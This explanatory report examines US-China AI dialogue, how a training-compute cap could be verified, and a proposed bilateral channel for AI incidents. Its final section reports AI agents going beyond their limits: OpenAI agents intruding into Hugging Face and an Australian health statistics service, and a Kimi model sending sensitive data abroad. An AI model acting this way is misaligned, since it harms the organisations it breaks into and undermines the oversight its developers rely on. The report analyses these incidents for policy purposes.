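# US-China talks and monitoring as preconditions for international AI safety agreements

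## Why an agreement would need talks and checks

In an international AI safety agreement, states promise to limit or supervise AI work that could do serious harm in other countries. Supporters of such agreements worry most about AI systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or that escape human control. American and Chinese companies develop the most capable AI, so an agreement that left out either country would leave much of the danger unaddressed. As of December 2026 the two governments have no agreement on what their developers may build, although Washington announced an official dialogue on AI with Beijing in September.

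Each government has a reason to wait for the other. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause the most advanced AI development if its risks became intolerable, because China might not pause as well. Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that Beijing has the same worry. If the Chinese government restrained its own companies but suspected American ones of continuing in secret, it would have good reason to break its commitment.

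A country that holds back alone might not be much safer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an uncontrolled AI system could do damage worldwide, in which case the careful country would be harmed as well as losing its competitive position. They also describe politicians in both countries backing away from stricter rules at home for fear of falling behind.

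### The assurance problem

Two rivals might both gain from a deal, but neither can be sure that the other will keep it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call this an assurance dilemma. The table below illustrates it with invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to the United States, and the second is its value to China. Higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
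|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither side can see what the other is doing, racing is the better choice for the United States whatever China does, because its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if China holds back and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison to explain why states without verification may be unable to reach good deals.

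Now suppose that a state that holds back has a probability *p* of noticing that its rival is racing, and that it then races too. A secret violator gets 4 if undetected and 1 if detected, for an average of 4 − 3*p*. Keeping the promise gives 3 if the other side keeps it too. Cheating is the worse choice when 4 − 3*p* is less than 3, or when *p* is greater than one third. Checks can therefore change a government's best choice even if they miss many violations.

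With detection possible, two outcomes are now stable. Either both countries hold back or both race. If the United States expects China to race, holding back gives it only *p* on average (0 when it fails to notice, 1 when it notices and responds), while racing from the start gives it 1. Each government's choice therefore depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to the other keeping its word. Holding back gives 3*q* + *p*(1 − *q*) and racing gives (4 − 3*p*)*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(2*p*). With a 50% chance of detection, a government needs to think its rival is more likely than not to comply. With an 80% chance, it needs to think only that the probability of compliance is above one in eight.

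Checks raise *p*, while talks can raise *q* by giving each government some idea of what the other wants and what it thinks it has promised. Talks also help when the checks are wrong. If the checks wrongly point to a violation one time in ten, and each false alarm sets off a race, honest compliance is worth 2.8 instead of 3, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 33% to 40%. A government that can ask about a suspicious reading before it reacts will set off fewer races by accident.

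How reliable detection must be depends on the numbers in the table, and nobody knows the real ones. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, detection has to work more than 78% of the time. That matters because some people expect the most advanced AI to give its owner a permanent military advantage, a possibility Harack (2026) raises in *AI Verification* while calling its likelihood unknown. Late detection also raises the required chance of detection. If racing alone is again worth 4, but a violator has gained enough by the time of discovery to be left with 2 instead of 1, the required chance rises from one third to one half. If the violator is left with 3, no chance of detection is high enough.

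To avoid discovering violations too late, nuclear inspectors estimate breakout time, which is how long a state would need, after it starts to break a rule, to gain what the rule is meant to prevent. They can then visit often enough to catch a violation within that time. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that AI has no mature science for such estimates, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly. Penalties help in a different way, by reducing what a violator is left with after discovery. Wagman therefore treats perfect verification as impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, to make compliance the rational choice.

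A government that prefers an open race to mutual restraint, because it expects to win or doubts the danger, has no reason to sign an agreement, even if every party's compliance could be checked.

### Why chips, and an example

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia or the Ascend series from its Chinese rival Huawei. The amount of calculation that chips perform, or could perform, is called compute and is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training makes or improves a model, while inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Verification is how one state gains confidence that another is keeping an agreed rule. It often starts from a declaration, which is a state's own statement of the chips, sites or training runs it has.

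Most proposals for verification concentrate on chips. Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those, send them abroad in seconds or carry them in their heads. Chips are scarce physical objects that inspectors can count, and only a few firms can make the advanced ones. Harack and colleagues add that other kinds of hardware do the same work much less well, so developers cannot easily replace the chips.

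Inspectors could track chips much as nuclear inspectors track uranium, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse explain why chips would reveal less about their use. An inspector at a nuclear plant can measure how far the operator has enriched the uranium, and weapons need much higher enrichment than power stations do. A calculation leaves no such trace in a chip. An inspector who finds 10,000 chips in a building learns how much computing the owner could do with them, but very little about what the owner has used them for.

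An invented agreement with two clauses shows what this means in practice:

- Neither state will train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP without approval.
- Each state will declare all its AI chips.

The cap is there to illustrate the method and is not a forecast of what the two governments would agree. It is convenient because the arithmetic is simple. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that rate. A month has about 2.6 million seconds. For 1,000 chips this gives:

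1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

1,000 H100s reach the cap in about a month. Compute grows with both the number of chips and the time they run, so 500 would need two months and 100 would need ten. A violator with few chips can still reach the cap by running them longer, unless the other side finds the chips first.

To check this agreement, each government has to find out whether the other's declared chips are being used as stated and whether the other has chips it hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues divide verification into these two problems. Failing at either is enough to defeat the cap, so even perfect monitoring of every declared data centre achieves little if 1,000 undeclared chips are running in a warehouse elsewhere.

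Inspections also cannot stop the cap from becoming less effective as algorithms improve, because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be stronger in later years than in the first. Harack and colleagues assume that such progress may be fast. They also assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to look beyond the largest data centres.

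### Where the two countries stand

The United States leads in AI models, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have followed seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' best models, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. These results may conflict less than they seem to, since a lag of some months can amount to a few points on a test. In July another Chinese model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world for general ability, according to *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*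 (Associated Press, 2026). It did much worse on hacking tests. When UK AISI and CAISI had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The gap in compute is far wider. In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye 2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power the buildings could use from the visible cooling equipment, and used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They converted the result into H100-equivalents, a unit in which one Nvidia H100 counts as 1 and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76. Their estimate for Horinger was 81,000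 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Chip production points in the same direction as the comparison of the two sites, which could mislead on its own. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. Epoch AI also considered a case in which Huawei smuggled in large amounts of the fast memory its chips need. Even with ten times its entire domestic memory supply for 2028, Huawei's output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

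The example cap is tiny compared with these figures. At the rate assumed above, Horinger would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under nine hours and Colossus 2 in well under an hour. A thousand H100-equivalents are little more than 1% of Horinger. Based on Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger*, they would draw about 2 megawatts if they used power as Horinger does, compared with 170 for the whole site. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate of 907,000 Ascend 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026. Around 1,300 of those, or one in every 700, would be enough to break the cap in a month. The American stock is larger, so Beijing would be looking for a still smaller fraction of the chips.

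The gap also means the two governments would not really have the same payoffs. An equal cap would take more from the country with more chips, and a freeze on chip numbers would keep the other country in second place.

### Promises that do not need checks

States do sign agreements they cannot verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to check either side's command systems.

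States can therefore sign an agreement without verification, but the Biological Weapons Convention gives mixed evidence on whether they can rely on such an agreement. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required little that it did not want to do anyway. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

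In the payoff table, a promise needs no checks if breaking it in secret is worth less than 3 to the violator. The nuclear statement may be such a promise, since neither president has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. But a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might see some use in an automatic response. A promise also needs no special checks if a breach is easy to see. Harack gives a parent's rule about brushing teeth as an example of an easily checked rule. A promise to answer an emergency telephone line is similar, because the caller notices at once when nobody picks up.

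Several kinds of AI agreement pass one of these tests or come close. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project, because members could see how the shared institution spends them. They say the same of agreements to share knowledge about AI risks, as long as the sender can tolerate the chance of misuse. They consider rules on what data centres compute unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. For detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

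The example cap is one of the rules on data centres. A country could gain by breaking it, and the other side would see nothing unusual from outside. Wagman would rather the two governments agree on when to slow down than on how fast to go, with a pause once certain warning signs appear, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. That might be easier to negotiate than a fixed cap, since it requires no sacrifice until the signs appear. But that growth would show up first in a company's internal records, which a foreign government cannot read without the company's cooperation or a spy.

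## Official and unofficial talks between Washington and Beijing

Two presidents could agree to the example cap on training at a summit, but their governments would still have to decide who can approve exceptions, and a year later one might want to ask the other about a training run that looked too large. Summits are poorly suited to either task because leaders meet for only a day or two. A standing dialogue can handle both. Each government names officials who stay responsible between meetings, so the other side knows whom to ask. These officials have a mandate, meaning their leaders' permission to discuss certain subjects and perhaps settle them. They can agree on an agenda in advance, pass technical questions to working groups of specialists, and open each meeting by checking progress on promises from the last one.

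Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1. In Track 2, outside experts such as professors and retired diplomats meet without serving officials, and in Track 1.5 the two groups meet. Only Track 1 talks can commit a government, but participants in the other two can try out ideas that no government has to defend in public.

### From Geneva to New York

The official talks on AI go back to a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Delegations met in Geneva the following May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written after the May 2026 summit but before the new talks began, gives the most detailed account of who took part. A senior director from the National Security Council, the White House's foreign policy staff, led the American side with the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology.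 China's delegation came from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint statement or project. The Americans described it as "candid and constructive" and the Chinese as "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but the two sides did not hold a second round.

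In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi made their statement about human control of nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter article on Chinese AI policy, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the statement. The meeting did come first, but the two presidents could have agreed on one sentence without it, and Asia Society says only that the statement came after the meeting. According to Asia Society, the statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments in mid-2026.

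The Geneva channel lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Asia Society mainly blames staffing: the channel was run by generalists from the White House and the State Department, with no institution behind them that could test advanced models or had authority over them. A simpler explanation is that a new administration dropped its predecessor's project, and one case is not enough to show which explanation is right. The staffing argument more convincingly explains why the meeting achieved so little. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also treat Geneva as a warning and want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts.

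Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. Washington made no matching announcement. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the results as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Asia Society reads Washington's silence on the dialogue as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready for it. The silence may also have been political, because Trump had been telling Americans that beating China was what mattered in AI.

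US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements, and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but that took about four months. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the two sides planned to meet shortly before Xi's visit to the United States.

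That meeting took place in New York on Sunday, September 20, as part of a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, opposite Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence about AI below the headline, and it adds no information. Four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", then in its eighth round. The two governments had last held a formal session on AI 28 months before the meeting.

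### The September texts

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on the last evening, and Beijing published its own list of eight results the next day. Each government described the dialogue and the incident channel in three sentences, which the table compares. The American text is as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese text is the official English version from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

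| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| **Purpose** | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
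| **Incidents** | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments' wording is so close that officials almost certainly drafted it together. The differences are small, although the one over the name is odd. The White House reported that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but Beijing wrote "AI" every time. This difference has no practical effect yet, but in an agreement with obligations the two governments would have to show that both terms cover the same systems. The two verbs in the second row also leave it unclear whether the dialogue already existed, presumably since New York, or the governments still had to set it up. A meeting in October would have met the American deadline but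 not the Chinese one.

Neither passage names a head of delegation, mentions working groups or gives a date after November. The mandate is only to "exchange views", so an official could explain the government's concerns about a cap on training but would need new instructions to negotiate one.

Beijing has also presented the talks as covering more than AI's risks. Guo's statement in May put promoting the development of AI ahead of improving its governance, and on September 28 China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). If Beijing expects technical cooperation, it may lose interest if Washington wants to discuss only risks.

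The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which Beijing did not connect to AI. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make relations depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes his view but otherwise finds no major breakthroughs.

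### November and Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the agenda on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Officials would compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also set up the direct channel for serious incidents. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding.

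This programme differed somewhat from the one in May. Press accounts of the speech do not mention keeping models from non-state actors, although testing models before release could serve that aim. The programme was also American, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that Beijing's public summary listed neither testing nor human authority over decisions as a subject.

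Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders held a summit on November 18 and 19. Afterwards, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If they did agree to this, they went further than Biden and Xi's statement in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

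There is little evidence for the understanding Bessent described. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said the two leaders saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is compatible with what Bessent described but does not single out military decisions or give commanders any orders. The Lima statement was also only one sentence, but both governments had published it, so each could quote it back to the other.

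It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate session. As of November 17, the day before the leaders gathered, the two governments had announced no date for it. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so officials may count the leaders' conversation there as the exchange. In that case, the dialogue has had one working session, in New York, and has otherwise relied on the summits it was supposed to supplement. Alternatively, officials may have met separately in Shenzhen without announcing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

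### AI in a trade channel

Bessent and He Lifeng led the only known session of the AI dialogue, and the Commerce Ministry placed it under the trade consultations they run. No published text puts them in charge of the dialogue.

Using the trade mechanism for AI talks has some advantages. It had already met eight times, and its lead negotiators know each other and have their leaders' backing. The officials who went to the earlier AI talks in Geneva lacked that standing. Asia Society notes that Trump gave Bessent authority over the trade negotiations from which the AI dialogue emerged, and that the Treasury is closer to the president than the White House cyber office, which has competed for control of AI policy.

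However, the Treasury has little experience with AI, and Bessent's small staff has to coordinate many other agencies. A trade channel also makes it easy to bargain over safety and commerce together. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. That is difficult when the same people negotiate tariffs in the same meeting, and when chips are both the subject of a trade dispute and what an agreement would have to count. Trade relations might also be too unstable to support a long technical process. In September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months.

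He Lifeng oversees finance and trade, but other officials hold much of the power over Chinese AI. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Communist Party commission above the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which vets generative AI services before the public can use them. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology, and Zhang Guoqing, another vice-premier, has influence over hardware standards and computing infrastructure. He Lifeng still has allies in the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, which is gaining influence over AI, but Asia Society concludes that China's negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most.

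Asia Society calls the general problem the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, most people who know how to test an advanced model lack the power to act on the results, and most people with that power cannot run the tests. To make good use of the talks, a government would need to bring together five functions. The table below shows where each function sits, according to Asia Society.

| Function | United States | China |
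|---|---|---|
| **Testing models** | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Research institutes, several of them in a network called CnAISDA |
| **Security review** | National Security Agency, cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
| **Industrial policy** | Commerce Department | NDRC, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| **Diplomacy** | State Department, with the Treasury in the lead | Foreign Ministry, with He Lifeng's trade team in the lead |
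| **Political decision** | The president | Xi and the top party leadership |

If Bessent and He agreed to the example cap, CAISI could not enforce it in the United States, because its arrangements with AI companies are voluntary and it has no say over releases. Asia Society found no other agency with a clear power to decide when the government must review a model. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to hand over their most capable models for up to 30 days of secret testing before release, but they can refuse. In China, the party leadership could probably impose a cap, but it would first have to get planners, regulators and security services to cooperate, and none of them takes orders from the trade negotiators.

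The June order also conflicts with Bessent's agenda. It provides for classified tests of hacking ability, so that adversaries cannot learn the government's thresholds. American officials can still tell the Chinese in general terms how to design a good test, but they could not easily say which result they would find worrying. A Chinese official would need to know that to recognise the same danger in a Chinese model.

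Asia Society suggests starting with subjects where secrecy is less of an obstacle and both governments have the same interest. It expects the process to take at least one or two years and to include technical exchanges between expert bodies, under political supervision, and a few narrow measures to build confidence. Cybersecurity and the misuse of biology would come first, and loss of control over AI might follow. Cybersecurity is a strange first subject, since Asia Society itself describes it as especially sensitive after Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. Its other suggestion, which concerns nuclear risks, looks more practical. The US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for these risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and neither government wants new countries or terrorists to learn how to build nuclear weapons.

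MacCarthy and Schonander favor a more modest dialogue in which the two sides exchange good technical practice but do not negotiate. Such a dialogue is much easier to start, but officials would need a second mandate before they could discuss a cap.

Asia Society accepts that mistrust is a more fundamental problem than disorganisation, but the two are hard to separate in practice. A government that badly wanted an agreement could appoint somebody to negotiate it, so the disorganisation may partly reflect how little either leadership has so far wanted one.

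### Who is missing

The publicly named participants in the New York talks were trade and finance officials. Others may have attended without being named, but neither government has announced a role for its military or its safety testers.

The absence of the armed forces is awkward after Shenzhen, because a treasury secretary made the claim about military AI. China's military follows AI through channels outside the civilian ministries, and He Lifeng has no authority over the military.

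The American AI safety body, CAISI, is a government agency, while the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutes that presented itself in February 2025. CnAISDA tests no models itself, but several of its members do, so American officials would have to choose among them. One of the obvious candidates, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist. Neither body is secure at home. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because of his past work at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

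Even suitable experts would face a dispute over access to models. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can assess a model properly without being able to use it. In Washington, this can sound like a request for sensitive American technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

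Companies know the most about the models, and Asia Society thinks any agreement will need a way to hear from them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the Beijing and Washington summits, according to The Straits Times. But Nvidia's main business is selling chips, and engineers from the companies that train the leading models could better explain how a cap would affect their work.

### What unofficial talks have passed on

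The best-known unofficial meetings on this subject are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements. The scientists met at Ditchley Park in England in 2023, and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. In Beijing they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University.

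These dialogues have a clear link to Chinese institutions through Yao, who later helped bring CnAISDA together. So did Xue Lan, another Tsinghua dean, who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. The dialogues' influence on policy is harder to show. China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued an AI safety framework in September 2024, and the version revised a year later covers loss of control and help with weapons. The scientists may have encouraged this coverage, but both concerns were common in published research by then.

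Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have worked together since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). On May 12, the day before Trump's visit began, CISS deputy director Xiao Qian called a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and proposed narrow steps instead. These included technical exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. By November, the incident channel and an exchange on testing were on the official agenda.

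That is a good match, but it cannot show that Xiao's proposals influenced the official talks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University asked for much the same two days later, and Cold War hotlines had already made a channel for incidents an obvious idea. Establishing influence would require a memo or a negotiator's recollection that traced the wording to the unofficial talks. Other ideas from the same group have not visibly reached either government. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao proposed extending the Lima statement to Britain, France and Russia, and adding detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen instead extends the statement to other military decisions, without any detail.

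The same caution applies to a consensus text from October 2025 published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026). American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on the digital economy agreed that AI carries risks no country can deal with alone, and that full decoupling of the two economies would be "unbearable". A year later Bessent told the same committee that Washington wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple" (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). The European Commission had been using that phrase since 2023.

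Chinese experts have a known route to their Foreign Ministry, which relies heavily on think tanks for advice on AI. One of these is the Tsinghua institute led by Xue Lan, where Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is honorary dean. But the ministry has little power over the agencies that manage Chinese AI. The route from experts to officials is even weaker on the American side. Asia Society found that US officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

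Unofficial talks can still warn negotiators of objections before they come up in official ones. In May, Cai wrote that China would exchange testing methods and incident reports on equal terms but would not submit to assessment or compliance rules written by the United States alone. Six months later, Bessent put pre-release model testing on the dialogue's agenda. By then, American negotiators could have known that Beijing might well agree to compare methods but was unlikely to adopt CAISI's tests.

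## A direct line for AI incidents

Dialogue sessions take place months apart, but a government that finds a foreign AI agent inside its power grid needs an explanation within hours. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents.

The United States and China agreed on the channel before settling how it would work. Bessent proposed it to He Lifeng in New York on September 20, and by the next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Beijing accepted within the week. Yet in early October Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In his November speech, he gave no start date and no details of how officials would handle an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Develop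 Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*).

### From incident to reply

Officials first need to know which events to report. In September the American proposal covered AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In November Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving either country's models. Beijing has published only the words "AI incidents", and the White House fact sheet does not define the term either (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

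The choice of wording would determine which real incidents are covered. In the spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely suggested that it was carrying material for nuclear weapons. Aircraft were in the air when officials noticed that a chatbot had produced the claim, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, as EconoTimes reported. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Bessent has mentioned a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. The table shows whether each of these four events would fall under the two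 American phrases and a stricter rule that a government might prefer. The answers are judgements, since nobody has defined the terms.

| Event | Could threaten national security | Serious incident involving one side's models | Direct effect on the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese ship** | Yes | Doubtful, as the model only gave a wrong answer | Yes |
| **Australian service** | Doubtful | Perhaps | No |
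| **Hugging Face** | Perhaps | Yes | None known |
| **Kimi data** | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |

The ship was probably the most dangerous of the four, but it might fall outside Bessent's November wording.

Somebody then has to decide whether to send the alert, which means telling a rival about a failure at home. Neither government has named a person or agency to make that decision. A duty officer could act in minutes but would hesitate to embarrass the country, while a cabinet member would have the authority but would first need a briefing. The governments could avoid both delays by listing events that the duty officer must report without asking anyone.

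Bessent has promised prompt notice, but neither government has published what a message would contain. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, suggests as a model the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow created in 1987 to exchange short messages in a fixed format. An AI version might have fields for the time, the model, the systems affected, whether the developer has stopped the activity, and whether the government intended it. Al-Sayed expects designing the form to help even before the first alert, because governments would have to think through technical and organisational questions they could otherwise put off.

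Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so an alert sent during one capital's working day will usually arrive at night in the other. Neither government has said who would be on duty, and China has several candidates. According to Geopolitechs, the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side of the 2024 talks, with support from the science ministry, the state planning agency (NDRC), the internet regulator (CAC) and the industry ministry. Whoever receives an alert must be able to reach the people who run the affected networks, and the armed forces if the event looks like an attack.

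A sender who hears nothing cannot tell whether the message got lost or the other side is ignoring it. An automatic receipt would show that the message arrived, and a reply from a named officer would show that a person had read it. Neither government has announced rules for acknowledging messages or for what the receiver may ask, such as whether the activity has stopped, whether it has reached the receiver's own systems and what signs to look for. Washington may be reluctant to accept a duty to answer such questions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

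The government sending an alert also needs some protection. The recipient could exploit a security flaw disclosed in the alert before anyone repairs it, publish the alert to humiliate the sender, or treat it as an admission of guilt and demand compensation. The two governments could promise not to do these things, but have not announced any such promise. The sender could hardly check whether the recipient was keeping a promise not to exploit security flaws, so a first alert would probably leave out technical details.

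### What an alert could have done in July

About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The intrusion lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability at the time, with some safeguards switched off, and calls the agents' actions unintended. An unreleased research model carried out much of the activity.

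Whether the Hugging Face incident crossed the threshold depends on the wording officials had used. Both companies are American, and no harm to China has come to light, so a rule limited to direct effects on the other country would have excluded it. But Bessent told the news site Axios that the September talks covered uncontrolled AI agents, as Brown reported, and it is hard to think of a clearer example than this incident. A channel that excluded it would miss much of what the two sides say they are worried about.

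OpenAI was in a position to know about the breach before either government. It says in its own report that it detected the behaviour, and it traces related activity back to May. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. An early warning would have been most useful then, but OpenAI did not yet understand what it was seeing. Once it did, the US government would have depended on the company to tell it. Al-Sayed notes that some recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them.

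To alert Beijing, the US government would therefore need a rule requiring developers to inform it within hours. Al-Sayed considers a channel pointless without regulation of AI companies. This is right about early warnings but seems too strong overall, because a government could still use the line to answer a question about an intrusion that the other side had found. Early warnings would be even harder to give for Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. If a user in a third country lost control of one, its developer and the Chinese government might both be unaware of it.

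An alert almost certainly could not have stopped the intrusion, since OpenAI could warn Hugging Face faster directly than through two governments. In China, however, it could have prompted developers who publish models on Hugging Face to check their accounts and files for damage, and laboratories running similar tests to look for the same behaviour in their own agents.

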